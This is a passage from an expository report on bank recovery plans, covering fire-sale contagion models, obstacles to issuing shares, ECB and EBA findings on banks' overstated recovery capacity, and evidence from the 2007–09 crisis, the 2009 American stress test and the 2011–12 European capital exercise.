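Taken literally, this result means that the sales would cause losses of more than twice the banks' equity. The figure depends heavily on the assumptions, especially that banks sell all their assets in proportion, including mortgages, and that €10 billion of sales lowers any asset's price by 0.1 per cent. When Greenwood and colleagues let banks sell only government bonds, the loss from sales fell to 23 per cent of equity, because price falls no longer spread to most of the assets on the banks' balance sheets. When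 they also let banks sell commercial property loans and mortgages, the loss rose to 240 per cent, and with company loans it reached 411 per cent. In this model, being able to sell more kinds of assets gives each bank more choice but can make the whole system more fragile.

The ranking of banks may be more reliable than the total. Banks' direct losses had almost no correlation with their losses from other banks' sales, so a bank can't use its own bad loans to judge its exposure to crowding. The economists also checked the ranking against share prices. Among 49 listed banks, those more exposed to others' sales had lost more of their market value by July 2011, even after allowing for their direct losses. But exposure to others' sales by itself explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in returns.

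A later estimate is much lower. Pekárek (2022), in *Simulace „systémového“ rizika v důsledku náhlých výprodejů aktiv*, combined two related models and applied them to the EBA's 2018 stress test. Fire sales raised the banks' total losses by 69 per cent, whereas in the 2011 exercise they had added about six times the original loss.

### Banks that sell only when they must

In the model above, a bank sells after any loss, however small. Cont and Schaanning (2017), in *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing*, doubt that banks would do this in a crisis, when selling is expensive. In their model, a bank sells only when its leverage, defined as assets divided by capital, exceeds a regulatory limit of 33. It then sells until its leverage is 5 per cent below the limit.

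A bank with capital C and leverage λ can absorb a loss of C(33 − λ)/32 before it has to sell. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 4, for example, has leverage of 25 and can absorb a loss of 1. The table compares its sales under the two rules.

| Loss | Sales to restore the old leverage of 25 | Sales only if leverage exceeds 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 26 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 20 |

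The threshold removes the sales after small losses. But sales grow quickly once banks cross it, and a larger shock pushes more banks across.

Cont and Schaanning also assume that banks cannot sell loans and mortgages in the short run, and they estimate a separate price impact for each type of bond. Their model runs for several rounds because falling prices can push more banks over the limit.

They applied it to European banks and found a tipping point. In a scenario with losses on Spanish property loans, fire sales became significant once those loans had lost 4 or 5 per cent of their value. They estimate that a reasonably severe official stress test would involve losses of 4 to 10 per cent, so the tipping point is at the lower end of the range supervisors already consider. Across the scenarios with significant fire sales, the sales cost banks between 20 and 40 per cent of their equity. In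 another scenario, with losses on commercial property in eastern Europe, no bank had to sell anything.

Real banks may fall somewhere between the two models, because their recovery plans set warning indicators above the regulatory minimum. If many banks act on these warnings, they will start selling after smaller shocks than Cont and Schaanning assume, but the sales may be smaller and more spread out.

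They also find that a supervisor can reproduce the total loss from fire sales by assuming a larger initial shock, but not how that loss is divided among banks. Some banks suffer from trouble in mortgage markets where they have never lent, because the banks that hold those mortgages sell bonds that both own. Making the scenario in one bank's recovery plan more severe is therefore a poor substitute for a calculation that includes other banks.

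### Whether outside buyers limit the discount

If sound loans sell for 80, an insurer, an investment fund or a foreign bank has a good reason to find the money to buy them. Allen and Gale describe a standard view in which an asset's price depends only on the cash it will generate. On this view, a large sale moves the price only if it reveals bad news about the asset.

Evidence from deep markets supports this objection. Greenwood and colleagues cite an estimate that a €16 billion bond issue by Deutsche Telekom moved prices by only 0.1 per cent. Cont and Schaanning estimate that selling €10 billion of US government bonds over 20 days would lower their price by far less than 0.01 per cent, compared with about 0.6 per cent for Portuguese government bonds. But they base these estimates on ordinary trading volumes and volatility, and their results worsen sharply if markets are thinner.

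Evidence from used aircraft, a specialised asset, supports Shleifer and Vishny. *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (Pulvino, 1998) found that airlines short of money sold aircraft at lower prices than their healthier rivals did. They were also more likely to sell to buyers outside the industry, particularly in downturns, but these buyers did not remove the discount. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025), a literature review, notes that investors often take a fire sale as a sign of weakness, which pushes prices down further.

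There is also a theoretical limit to what outsiders will pay. Allen and Gale argue that investors keep cash ready for such purchases only if prices sometimes fall far enough to make holding it worthwhile. Suppose a fund gives up 2 per cent a year by holding cash, and fire sales happen once in 20 years. To break even, it must earn about 40 per cent on its cash in each sale, so it will pay only about 71 for loans worth 100. If fire sales happened every five years, it would pay about 91. Investors who hold cash for other reasons, or can raise it quickly, can pay more.

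Both prices are below the break-even of 92 in the earlier example. Outside buyers could therefore prevent a collapse in prices without making the loan sale worthwhile. Cont and Schaanning, for instance, allow for outside buyers by assuming that prices never fall below half their starting level. That floor would protect the buyers' profits much better than it would protect the banks' capital ratios.

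Selling a subsidiary can still raise a bank's ratio at a much larger discount if the business is worth more than its book value. The imaginary bank in the first section hoped to sell its asset management arm, which had a book value of 2, for 4. By the formula above, the sale would raise the bank's ratio at any price over about 1.86, so it would still help if the buyer cut its offer by half. However, there may be only one buyer.

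Recovery options also work better when banks have more time. Many models assume that prices stay down after a fire sale, but *Robust Optimal Strategies for Early Liquidation in Financial Systems* (2026) allows them to recover partly. Outside buyers may also find the money within the 18 months that the EBA allows for a recovery option to increase a bank's capital, but a bank that needs cash this week can't wait for them.

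### Why investors may refuse new shares

In *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have*, Myers and Majluf (1984) explained why announcing a share issue can be bad news. Managers know more than investors about what their firm is worth. If they act for their existing shareholders, they prefer to issue shares when the price is too high.

Suppose a bank's shares are worth 12 in total if its loans are sound and 4 if they are bad. Investors can't tell which, so they value the shares at 8. If the bank raises 4 at that valuation, the new investors receive one third of the enlarged bank. If the loans are sound, the enlarged bank is worth 16 and the new investors' third is worth 5.33, so the old shareholders lose 1.33. If the loans are bad, the old shareholders gain 1.33. A sound bank will therefore not issue shares unless raising the capital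 brings its existing shareholders a further benefit of more than 1.33, perhaps by keeping the bank out of resolution. Investors realise this, conclude that a bank willing to issue probably has bad loans, and offer less. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

In calmer times, investors might know that the shares were worth either 9 or 7. Issuing new shares would then cost the sound bank's shareholders only 0.33. A shock that makes every bank's loans harder to value raises this cost for all of them, even if only one wants to issue shares.

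But adverse selection can become less of a problem when a supervisor orders every bank to raise capital. Investors then learn nothing about a particular bank from its share issue, so they can keep valuing the shares at 8. The shareholders of sound banks still subsidize those of weak ones, and investors still need enough money to buy all the shares.

Debt overhang is a separate obstacle, and it remains even if investors can value the bank accurately. Suppose a bank owes 100, and its assets will turn out to be worth either 110 or 90, with equal probability. The shareholders will get 10 or nothing, so their shares are worth 5 on average. If the bank raises 10 in new capital and keeps it as cash, it can repay its creditors in full in either case, which makes them better off by 5 on average. All the shares together will then be worth 20 or nothing, or 10 on average, and the new investors need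 all of that to justify the 10 they put in. The old shareholders are left with nothing, so they will vote against raising the capital if they can.

For this reason, Braouezec and Wagalath assume that a bank below its minimum capital ratio can't issue shares at all. This assumption is too strong as a general rule, since a bank may gain more from survival than the example allows. Shareholders' interests also affect what banks do instead of issuing shares. In Kirti and Narasiman's model in *How is the likelihood of fire sales in a crisis affected*, banks that act for their shareholders concentrate on one asset and sell the others. Whether they sell their risky assets depends strongly on how regulators design the capital requirement.

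Share issues and asset sales are substitutes, so a bank that has trouble with one must do more of the other. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of a bank with assets of 10, debt of 8 and equity of 2, which loses 1. To return to its old debt ratio through sales alone, it must sell assets worth 4. If it raises 0.5 by issuing shares, it needs to sell only 1.5. The smaller sale also protects other banks that own the same assets, but they don't pay the issuing bank's shareholders for this benefit. Shareholders therefore have less reason to support issuing shares than would be good for the banking system.

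### Why banks come to resemble one another

Crowding is worse when banks own the same assets. Wagner (2011), in *Systemic Liquidation Risk and the Diversity–Diversification Trade-Off*, describes how diversification, which is ordinarily prudent, encourages this. Diversifying makes an investor safer, but it also makes their holdings more like those of other diversified investors, so they are more likely to have to sell at the same time.

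Suppose there are two banks and two unrelated loan books. Each book returns between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and a bank must sell assets if it earns less than 10. If each bank owns one book, each has a 10 per cent chance of having to sell, and there is a 1 per cent chance that both must. If each bank instead owns half of each book, its chance of having to sell falls to 2 per cent, but the chance that both must sell doubles to 2 per cent because they always earn the same amount. For example, returns of 3 and 15 would force only one of the specialised banks to sell, but would force both diversified banks to sell because each would earn 9.

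Each bank's supervisor would welcome the fall from 10 per cent to 2, but someone concerned with crowding would worry about the banks selling together. In Wagner's model, investors who foresee the cost of selling together don't fully diversify, and they hold different portfolios.

Greenwood and colleagues find that similarity between banks' holdings can also reduce losses from fire sales. Suppose there are two similar banks and two assets that differ only in liquidity, so that selling the illiquid asset moves its price three times as much as selling the liquid one. If a shock hits the illiquid asset, fire-sale losses are a third lower when both banks own both assets than when each owns only one, because the banks can sell some of the liquid asset instead. If the shock hits the liquid asset, owning both doubles the losses, because the banks also have to sell some of the illiquid one. Similarity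 is therefore most harmful when a shock to a liquid asset forces banks to sell illiquid assets as well.

Banks may also want to resemble one another because they expect a rescue if they fail together. In the model in *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007), surviving banks can buy a single failed bank. But when many fail, the survivors can't afford them all, and the authorities may find it cheaper to rescue some. A bank's owners therefore do better if it fails along with others than if it fails alone.

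Suppose each of two banks has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Each bank's owners get 5 if both banks fail and the authority rescues them, 2 if their bank survives and buys the other cheaply, and nothing if their bank fails alone. If the banks own the same assets, they fail together, and the expected value of a rescue to each bank's owners is 0.5. If they own unrelated assets, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent, and the chance that a given bank survives to buy the other is 9 per cent. Together these chances are worth 0.23, so the owners prefer that the banks own the same assets.

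If shareholders lose everything in every failure, copying is worth nothing and being different is worth 0.18. A resolution authority that reliably imposes losses on shareholders could therefore reduce crowding before a crisis by making it more profitable to be the bank with money left to spend. In *Cash-in-the-Market Pricing and Optimal Resolution of Bank Failures* (2008), Acharya and Yorulmazer proposed that the authority could also strengthen this incentive by lending to surviving banks so that they can buy the failed ones, which rewards owners whose bank survives when others fail.

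## What supervisors found when they read the plans

How much harm crowding can do depends partly on how heavily banks rely on outside buyers and investors. Recovery plans are confidential, so the public can't look this up. But the EBA and the ECB have compared large numbers of plans and published the averages, and in 2021 the ECB also estimated how much banks had overstated the benefits of their recovery options.

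### How fast banks expected to sell

The 23 banking groups in the EBA's 2017 comparison had submitted their plans in the second half of 2016. EBA staff compared the plans but did not grade them. Nearly all the groups listed selling a subsidiary and offering shares to the public as options, so the staff could compare how long each group expected these to take.

Estimates for selling a subsidiary ranged from one to 36 months. The shortest was for a company that existed only to issue bonds, and the longest was for selling several subsidiaries in different countries in a single deal. About 70 per cent of the groups expected a sale to take less than 12 months, even at the upper end of their estimates. Estimates for a public share offer ranged from one to eight months, and about 80 per cent of the groups expected to need no more than four.

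Four months may be realistic for one bank. But if a common shock led most of these groups to start within a few weeks of each other, most of their share offers would reach investors in the same four months. Disposals would be more spread out, so buyers would have longer to find the money.

The EBA was more critical of the assumptions behind the estimates. Almost half of the plans gave very little detail to support their calculations. Some plans used the same assumptions in every scenario, which implies that a subsidiary would sell for as much in a system-wide crisis as when only its owner was in trouble. Some banks applied one discount to all their subsidiaries, or one timetable to sales in quite different countries.

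About a third of the plans explained in detail how the bank had chosen the discount on new shares, often by looking at what it or its competitors had accepted in the financial crisis. This is one of the better methods for a bank that can't see other banks' plans, because many banks were raising capital in that crisis and the discounts already reflect some crowding. However, the next crisis may involve more banks or fewer investors.

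Only about half of the plans discussed who might buy the businesses for sale and how a severe crisis could affect those buyers. If a plan doesn't even identify the type of buyer, a supervisor can't check whether other banks are relying on the same type.

The banks also listed remedies in case no buyer came forward, such as drawing up lists of possible purchasers, hiring advisers and staying in touch with investors. These steps may help a bank reach a buyer before its competitors do, but they don't give the buyer any more money. Another listed remedy reduces the cash the buyer needs, because the seller keeps a stake in the business or lends the buyer part of the price. The imaginary bank in the first section could sell its asset management arm for 4 and lend the buyer 2 of that. If the loan has a risk weight of 100 per cent, the bank's CET1 ratio would rise to 10.3 per cent instead of 10.7.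 Its LCR would rise to 138 per cent instead of 150. The bank would give up half of the cash but keep most of the improvement in its capital ratio, and it would take the risk that the buyer won't repay.

Some banks proposed getting a firm commitment from an underwriter to buy an entire share issue. This protects a bank if it gets the commitment before the shock. After the shock, every bank would be asking a few underwriters for commitments, and many of those underwriters would be banks with losses of their own.

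### Seven disposals at once

The ECB has a larger sample, because the banks under its direct supervision report their options in a standard template. Its *Report on recovery plans* (2018) draws on three rounds of assessments and the 2017 templates.

On average, those banks expected their options to raise their CET1 ratio by 13 percentage points and their LCR by 220 percentage points within a year. Their average CET1 ratio was already close to 13%, so they were in effect claiming that they could roughly double it. The imaginary bank had capital of 4 and risk-weighted assets of 58 after its loss. If its risk-weighted assets stayed the same, a gain of 13 points would take about 7.5 of new capital, which is more than it had before the loss.

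The ECB concluded that banks tend to overestimate their recovery capacity. Some plans assumed that every option would be available at all times and at full value. Some described selling a loan portfolio and then securitising the same loans. Liquidity figures could be too high because some banks counted the same measure in both their recovery plan and their separate contingency plan for cash shortages, or too low because others left the contingency measures out of the recovery plan.

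The ECB also counted how many disposals each bank believed it could carry out at once. Of the 93 banks in its chart, 32 planned none, 14 planned one, and 28 planned seven or more. The ECB objected that many of these banks had ignored how so many sales would affect prices and what they would signal to the market.

The ECB raised this objection about each bank separately. Together, the banks in the chart believed they could carry out at least 270 disposals. No plausible crisis would require all of them, and many of the businesses would attract different bidders. Still, if a shock led banks to pursue only a tenth of these sales, at least 27 businesses would come onto the market at about the same time, in addition to anything insurers or industrial companies were selling. The ECB has the plans, so it could compare the likely buyers, but it published only the number of disposals per bank.

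The ECB's *Benchmarking of Recovery Plans (cycle 2018/19)*, which analysed 85 templates from 2018, found that the average capacity that banks claimed had fallen since the previous round but was "still rather high".

Supervisors' feedback can also make banks' plans more alike. According to the ECB's *Benchmarking for better recovery plans*, the ECB told the largest international banks that they listed very few asset sales compared with other types of bank, and in the next round those banks listed noticeably more. The ECB presents this as a benefit of sharing its comparisons, and it is one for a bank that gets into trouble alone. But if a shock hit many banks at once, the largest banks could end up selling in the same markets where smaller banks already planned to sell. Whether this makes the system weaker depends on what the large banks would have done otherwise. If they would have issued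 more shares, the change may only move the crowding from the market for new shares to the markets for assets.

### What remains if two markets close

The ECB's *Benchmarking of Recovery Plans* covers the 2019 plans, which banks wrote before the pandemic. The ECB assessed 96 plans by July 2020 and analysed the templates of 93 banks. Eight of these banks were among the world's most systemically important, and 13 had assets of less than €30 billion.

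The ECB asked how much capacity would be left if banks could neither raise new capital nor sell subsidiaries. It removed those two kinds of option from each bank's own figures, without changing the value of the others. On average, the banks lost 60.5 per cent of their capital capacity in their best scenario.

For liquidity, the ECB excluded wholesale funding and any cash from share issues and disposals. Banks lost 27 per cent of their liquidity capacity in their best scenario, and the average loss over six months ranged from 27 to 36 per cent across scenarios. The smaller loss is partly due to the ECB's assumption that banks could still borrow from central banks' standard facilities.

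The remaining cash would also arrive more slowly. According to the ECB's *COVID-19 exposes weaknesses in banks’ recovery plans* (2021), a bank would need six months to obtain half of its liquidity capacity under pandemic conditions, compared with three under the original assumptions. Either period is far too long for a bank whose depositors are withdrawing their money this week, so the options that work in the first few days matter much more than total capacity.

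The ECB based the 60 per cent figure on an assumption that these markets had closed, not on an observed closure. It called the conditions extreme and did not estimate how likely they were to occur together. The calculation also does not separate the effects of a common cause from those of crowding.

The figure is an upper limit on only part of the damage from crowding. However many banks compete to issue shares and sell subsidiaries, they can't lose more than those options were supposed to bring, about 60 per cent of the average capital capacity. The total loss could be larger because the ECB counted sales of loans and other assets at full value, even though a price fall of a few per cent can make such a sale useless for raising the capital ratio.

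Many of the warning indicators in banks' plans track the economy or financial markets, and the pandemic also showed that these can react late. By the end of August 2020, only 28 per cent of the large banks had reported that an economic indicator had crossed its warning level, although forecasters had estimated in July that the euro area economy shrank by more than 12 per cent in the second quarter. The ECB concluded that such indicators are too backward-looking.

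In a common shock, a late warning could leave a bank behind others in the search for buyers. It could also prompt many banks to act on the same day if they use similar warning levels for GDP, because statistical offices publish a country's GDP figure to everyone at once. An indicator based on a bank's own losses would be less likely to have that effect.

### Why a longer list can add little

The average number of options per plan rose from 21 in 2017 to 22 in 2018 and 27 in 2019. The average capacity that banks claimed fell from 2017 to 2018 even though they listed more options, so the number of options is a poor measure of what they would bring. The added options may still have been worth something, because banks may have lowered the value of old ones at the same time.

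Much of the capacity came from very few options. The ECB found that at 37.5 per cent of the banks, two options supplied 80 per cent of the capacity. At 16 per cent of the banks, a single option supplied at least 80 per cent of the capital capacity. Three banks relied on one option for all their capital capacity, and five did so for all their liquidity capacity.

Raising capital, through a share issue or by other means, was often the most important type of option. It supplied more than half of the capital capacity at 26 of the 93 banks, and all of it at two of them. If investors refused to buy, those two banks would lose all their capacity, compared with an average loss of 60 per cent.

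The table compares two invented banks. Bank A expects a share issue and the sale of a subsidiary to raise its CET1 ratio by a combined 4 percentage points. It also has 20 small options worth 0.05 points each, and then adds five more small options. Bank B has ten options worth 0.5 points each, two of which depend on investors or buyers.

| | Number of options | Claimed gain in CET1 ratio | Gain if share issues and disposals fail |
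|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A, original list | 22 | 5.00 points | 1.00 point |
| Bank A, longer list | 27 | 5.25 points | 1.25 points |
| Bank B | 10 | 5.00 points | 4.00 points |

Bank A has the longest list of options and is the most exposed to a closed market. Its five new options still help, because they add a quarter to what it would have left in a crisis. If they are cuts to costs or lending, it can also begin them without finding a buyer. But it would need 55 more options of the same size to match what Bank B would have left then.

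Adding large options of the same kind would not solve the problem either. If Bank A listed three more subsidiaries for sale, its claimed gain would rise and its two largest options would supply a smaller share of the total, but it would still depend on buyers for most of its capacity. A supervisor therefore needs to know which options would fail together, and the two largest options' share is only a rough guide to that.

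### Why supervisors cut capacity by 15 per cent, not 60

After these findings, the ECB examined banks' estimates more closely in its next assessments and reported the results in *Challenging banks’ capacity to recover from severe crises* (2021). Supervisors used a very severe stress scenario, checked the gains banks expected from each option and questioned the assumptions behind them. They judged that banks could improve their capital by 15 per cent less than the banks had estimated. The options for restoring liquidity were largely effective.

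This cut is much smaller than 60 per cent because the ECB used a different method. In the earlier exercise, it assumed that share issues and disposals would yield nothing and accepted the banks' figures for everything else. In the later one, supervisors estimated what each option would probably yield under severe stress, and they evidently expected that banks could issue some shares and sell some subsidiaries.

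Suppose a bank claims that its options would raise its CET1 ratio by 5 points, with 3 of those points coming from share issues and disposals, the same proportion as in the ECB's average. The last row of the table assumes that supervisors apply all their cuts to share issues and disposals.

| | Share issues and disposals | Other options | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own estimate | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | – |
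| Both markets closed | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −60% |
| Supervisors' adjustment | 2.25 | 2.00 | 4.25 | −15% |

On these figures, a cut of 15 per cent means that supervisors still expected share issues and disposals to bring in at least three quarters of what the bank expected, and more if they made some of their cuts to other options.

If a share m of a bank's capacity comes from these options and they deliver a fraction f of what the bank expected, the bank loses m × (1 − f) of its total capacity, provided the other options hold their value. With m at 60 per cent, the loss is 60 per cent if f is zero and 15 per cent if f is three quarters. If ten banks tried to issue shares and sell subsidiaries but could raise only half of what they had planned, f would be one half and they would lose 30 per cent on average. Individual losses could range from nothing for the first banks to sell to the full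 60 per cent for the last.

The two problems can also occur together. If the markets closed and the bank in the example had also overstated its other options by 15 per cent, it would have 1.7 points left, a loss of 66 per cent.

Neither figure is a forecast for a particular crisis. The 15 per cent cut is the better guide to how optimistic banks were, because supervisors examined the evidence for each option. But the ECB published only the average, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cut was for weak markets, slow sales or competition from other banks. It did not describe supervisors adding up the shares that different banks planned to issue or the businesses they planned to sell. If they did not do this, a 15 per cent cut is too small for a shock that drives many banks to the same investors.

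The ECB's other findings also suggest that banks' assessments were least reliable for options that depend on other people. Supervisors disagreed in almost 30 per cent of cases where a bank had rated an option highly feasible under stress. For capital increases and disposals, they judged the timetable too short in 25 per cent of cases. Banks were most realistic about the timing of cost savings, commercial measures such as changes in pricing, and reductions in risk, all of which they control mostly or entirely themselves.

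Supervisors disputed almost 30 per cent of the highly feasible options but reduced the total by only 15 per cent. This may be because an option can still count after dropping from high to medium feasibility. The disputed options may also have been smaller than average, and a slow sale still adds to the total if the bank completes it within the period supervisors allow.

Banks that specialised in asset management, custody (holding securities for clients), investment banking or promotional lending had somewhat more capital capacity under stress than universal banks, which offer a broad range of services. The ECB thought this showed that a bank's business model may affect its capacity, but it didn't accept a smaller presence abroad, local conditions or a bank's own difficulties as an excuse for a low figure. It suggested that banks prepare their existing options better or add new ones, after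 weighing the cost against the added resilience. Preparation would help with slow timetables, but if every bank prepares equally well, they may only reach the same buyers sooner.

### What banks have rehearsed since 2023

Neither authority appears to have published new average capacity figures since 2021. The 2019 calculation covered capital gained within 12 months, whereas the EBA's 2023 guidelines allow 18 months, so banks can count slower disposals. Banks might therefore report more capacity today and also depend more on buyers.

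The newest comparison, the EBA's *Report on recovery plans dry runs* (2026), covers rehearsals of recovery plans, which supervisors call dry runs. It is based on the plans that 16 cross-border groups from ten countries submitted in the second half of 2024. EU law doesn't explicitly require banks to rehearse their recovery plans, but two thirds of the groups had done so at least once.

Banks usually spent weeks or months preparing a rehearsal, which then lasted between an hour and a couple of days. They most often practised raising cash, for example by pledging collateral, issuing debt or selling securities. Some used a test version of their real computer systems. Many also practised the chain of decisions that should follow when an indicator crosses its warning level. No group rehearsed its whole plan at once.

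These exercises can reveal practical faults that are hard to see in a written plan, such as a committee that takes too long to meet. In a few cases, banks raised or lowered their estimate of an option's feasibility after trying it. Banks seem to have learned little from other rehearsals. The EBA found that when a bank held one only because its supervisor had asked, the result was generally positive, with no lessons and no follow-up.

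Supervisors found in 2021 that liquidity options were largely effective. Their main doubts were about capital increases and disposals, which banks have rehearsed less. The focus on liquidity is understandable, because several American banks failed in the spring of 2023 and some of the European banks wanted to know whether they could survive an extreme shortage of cash. A bank can also practise assembling the documents for a sale and getting its board's approval, which could shorten some of the timetables that supervisors considered unrealistic, but it wouldn't learn what a buyer would pay in a crisis.

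Supervisors seldom took part in the dry runs, and most learned of the results from the next version of the plan. Central banks sometimes joined to test their lending facilities. In 2025, the ECB worked on several crisis simulations with the Single Resolution Board, the authority that handles the failure of large banks in the euro area, but each concerned a specific bank. Some banks told the EBA they planned to involve their supervisors more closely. If several banks did so for the same scenario, a supervisor could compare which investors and buyers each intended to call.

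## What happened when banks used these options in past crises

Unlike rehearsals, past crises provide evidence of how recovery options work in a real crisis, though only for the options banks tried. Few banks had recovery plans in today's sense before 2011, but they sold shares, loans and subsidiaries much as banks would under today's plans.

Some of these attempts may have failed for reasons other than crowding, such as a problem affecting many banks at once or investors' distrust of a particular bank. If one bank can sell shares in a month when a similar bank can't, distrust of the second bank is the more likely explanation. Crowding is harder to identify because public records rarely show whether sound banks raised less, or paid more, as more banks looked for money.

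### Early and late investors, 2007–09

Banks that lost money on American mortgages in 2007 replaced their lost capital fairly easily at first, much of it from government-owned investment funds. Between November 2007 and January 2008, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put $7.5 billion into Citigroup, the China Investment Corporation put $5 billion into Morgan Stanley, and Singapore's GIC agreed to put CHF 11 billion into UBS. Bank shares kept falling, which soon left these investors with large paper losses, and such funds became much less willing to buy.

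Crowding may have played some part, because several large banks went to the same small group of funds. But the funds still had money. They had learned that bank shares could fall much further, which would have deterred them even if only one bank had asked.

In 2008, British banks raised capital through rights issues, which offer new shares to existing shareholders at a discount. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) raised £12 billion this way in the spring, and its shareholders took up about 95 per cent of the offer. HBOS sought £4 billion in July, and its shareholders took up about 8 per cent. HBOS shares had traded below the offer price for much of the offer period, so investors could buy them more cheaply on the stock exchange. HBOS still received the £4 billion because it had secured underwriters while they were still willing to commit.

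Neither issue was large enough, and both banks needed government capital in October, after Lehman Brothers failed. RBS then offered its shareholders another £15 billion of shares, again at more than the market price. Shareholders bought about 0.2 per cent of them, and the government bought the rest.

Some banks still found private investors that autumn. The Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ put $9 billion into Morgan Stanley in October, and Barclays raised about £7 billion, mostly from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. In the spring of 2009, HSBC raised £12.5 billion by offering new shares to its shareholders, who bought about 97 per cent of them. The crisis had made capital scarcer for every bank, and investors chose among banks based on how much they trusted them.

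These successes don't prove that private options would have been enough. Morgan Stanley received its money the same weekend that the American government was preparing to put capital into nine large banks, including Morgan Stanley. Nobody can say whether the Japanese investors would have gone ahead if they had expected the government to stay out.

### The American stress test of 2009

The best evidence that many banks can raise capital at the same time comes from the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), a stress test of the 19 largest American banking groups. In May 2009, the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that these groups could lose about $600 billion over two years if the recession deepened. Ten of them needed a combined $185 billion of additional common equity, or securities that could convert into it. They had already covered $110 billion, mostly by raising it or obtaining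 binding commitments, and still needed about $75 billion.

The ten banks had to submit plans by 8 June and complete them by 9 November, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which monitored the bank rescue for Congress. On the day of the November deadline, the Federal Reserve (2009) reported that nine had completed their plans. *9 Of 10 Bank Holding Companies Make The Cut* (McIntyre, 2009) lists the main sources of the capital.

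| Source | Amount | Share of the $74.6 billion required |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | $39 billion | 52% |
| Preferred shares converted into common shares | $23 billion | 31% |
| Sales of businesses and assets | $9 billion | 12% |

Employee share plans and revenue above what supervisors had expected also helped. Altogether, the ten banks' common equity rose by more than $77 billion, according to a release reprinted by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009).

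Only about half of the requirement came from selling new shares. In a conversion, investors exchange preferred shares, which have a prior claim to dividends, for common shares, which absorb losses first. This makes the bank's capital better at absorbing losses but brings in no cash. The investors have to agree, but they don't have to put in new money, so one bank's conversion does little to hinder another's.

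Even so, $39 billion of new shares in six months is a large amount, and the ten banks were not the only sellers. Some of the tested banks also had to issue a significant amount of common stock before they could repay earlier government capital (OCC, 2010). These additional issues should have been difficult if the market had been close to its limit, but the OCC recalled that private markets "opened wide", which surprised policymakers. It attributed this to the stress test, which had replaced uncertainty about banks' losses with capital needs that private investors seemed able to meet.

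This fits the theory that adverse selection matters less when a supervisor orders banks to raise capital. The supervisors also published their loss estimates, which gave investors a better idea of what they were buying. Bernanke (2010), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, credited the exercise with helping restore confidence, though he was chairman of the Federal Reserve and was assessing his own institution's work.

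GMAC, a car lender that needed $11.5 billion, was the only bank to miss its target. It turned to the government's rescue fund for the rest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GMAC only major bank that needs more bailout money, Fed says*. The Daily Herald reported that investors would have demanded high interest rates to cover the risk of GMAC failing. Nine other banks met their targets over the same months, so distrust of GMAC is a better explanation for its shortfall than a closed market. Crowding could still have made things worse for GMAC if investors choosing among ten banks left the weakest until last.

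SCAP is the strongest counterexample to the view that recovery options fail when many banks need them at once, but the conditions were unusual. The GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) explains that the test was part of a government programme that offered capital to any tested bank that couldn't raise it privately. Investors who bought new shares in these banks therefore had less reason to fear that a bank would collapse if it couldn't sell the rest. The banks' creditors were safer too, so they had less reason to withdraw their money while the banks raised capital. Share prices had also been recovering since March, two months before the results came out.

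The backstop, the published results and the rising market all worked in the same direction at the same time, so the effect of the backstop can't be separated from the other two. No group of large American banks went through the same test without a backstop. We also can't tell from the amounts raised whether crowding lowered the price of the shares. Every issue sold, but a bank can meet its target by selling shares very cheaply.

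### One target for Europe's banks, 2011–12

Two years later, European banks had to raise their capital at the same time, in much worse conditions. Investors doubted whether several euro area governments would repay their debts, and banks held a lot of those governments' bonds. In October 2011, the EBA announced that large banks would need a core tier 1 ratio (a forerunner of the CET1 ratio) of 9 per cent by the end of June 2012, up from the previous requirement of 5 per cent. They also needed an extra buffer against losses on government bonds.

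Of the 71 banks in the exercise, 37 fell short, by a total of €115 billion. According to the EBA's *Final report on the implementation of Capital Plans* (2012), 27 of them carried out their own capital plans to cover a shortfall of €76 billion. The other ten, which accounted for about a third of the original shortfall, were six Greek banks in an international rescue programme and four banks in deep restructuring, including Dexia and Bankia. The results for the 27 therefore leave out many of the banks that were least likely to find private capital.

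The banks submitted their plans in January 2012, and the EBA (2012) published a breakdown in February. The table compares this breakdown with the final results. The planned amounts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages. They also include Bankia, which had a shortfall of only €1.3 billion. The final amounts include a €6.4 billion conversion that was due in October.

| Measure | Planned | Final |
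|---|---|---|
| New shares, retained earnings and conversions into shares | €63 billion | €50.0 billion |
| New convertible securities | €6 billion | €7.6 billion |
| Other changes that increased capital | €7 billion | €25.5 billion |
| Sales of assets | €7 billion | €6.9 billion |
| Less lending | €3 billion | €3.9 billion |
| New risk models and other cuts in risk-weighted assets | €13 billion | €21.7 billion |
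| Total | €98 billion | €115.7 billion |

The banks ended up with far more than the €76 billion they needed, but shares and earnings brought in about €13 billion less than planned. Other changes to capital brought in about €18 billion more than planned, and many of these didn't involve investors. For instance, regulators deduct goodwill (the amount paid for an acquisition above the value of its net assets) and other intangible assets from core capital because they absorb losses poorly. Smaller deductions for these assets contributed roughly €13 billion, and changes in exchange rates contributed almost €4 billion.

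The lower figure for shares and earnings could be a sign of crowding, but the category includes profits as well as share issues, and the banks may have earned less than they forecast. Some may also have decided not to sell shares because they had found an easier way to reach 9 per cent. If they never approached investors, there is no record of what investors would have paid.

Banks' asset sales matched their plans almost exactly. A few banks made most of the sales, mainly of assets outside their core business, especially dollar assets outside the EU. These banks were selling for the same reason, having lost access to dollar funding in late 2011. The close match with the plans is mildly reassuring about crowding. But the banks wrote these plans in the middle of the crisis, five months before the deadline, when they could already see what buyers were offering. A firm writing a recovery plan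 in a calm year has to guess what buyers would offer in a crisis.

Public money also contributed to the results. In July 2012, seven of the 27 banks were relying on government backstops to reach the target, EUbusiness reported. Monte dei Paschi di Siena needed up to €2 billion from Italy. Two Cypriot banks couldn't reach the target through the private market, and Cyprus then had to ask for international help. In their case, distrust of the banks is hard to separate from distrust of their government.

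### Whether the banks cut lending instead

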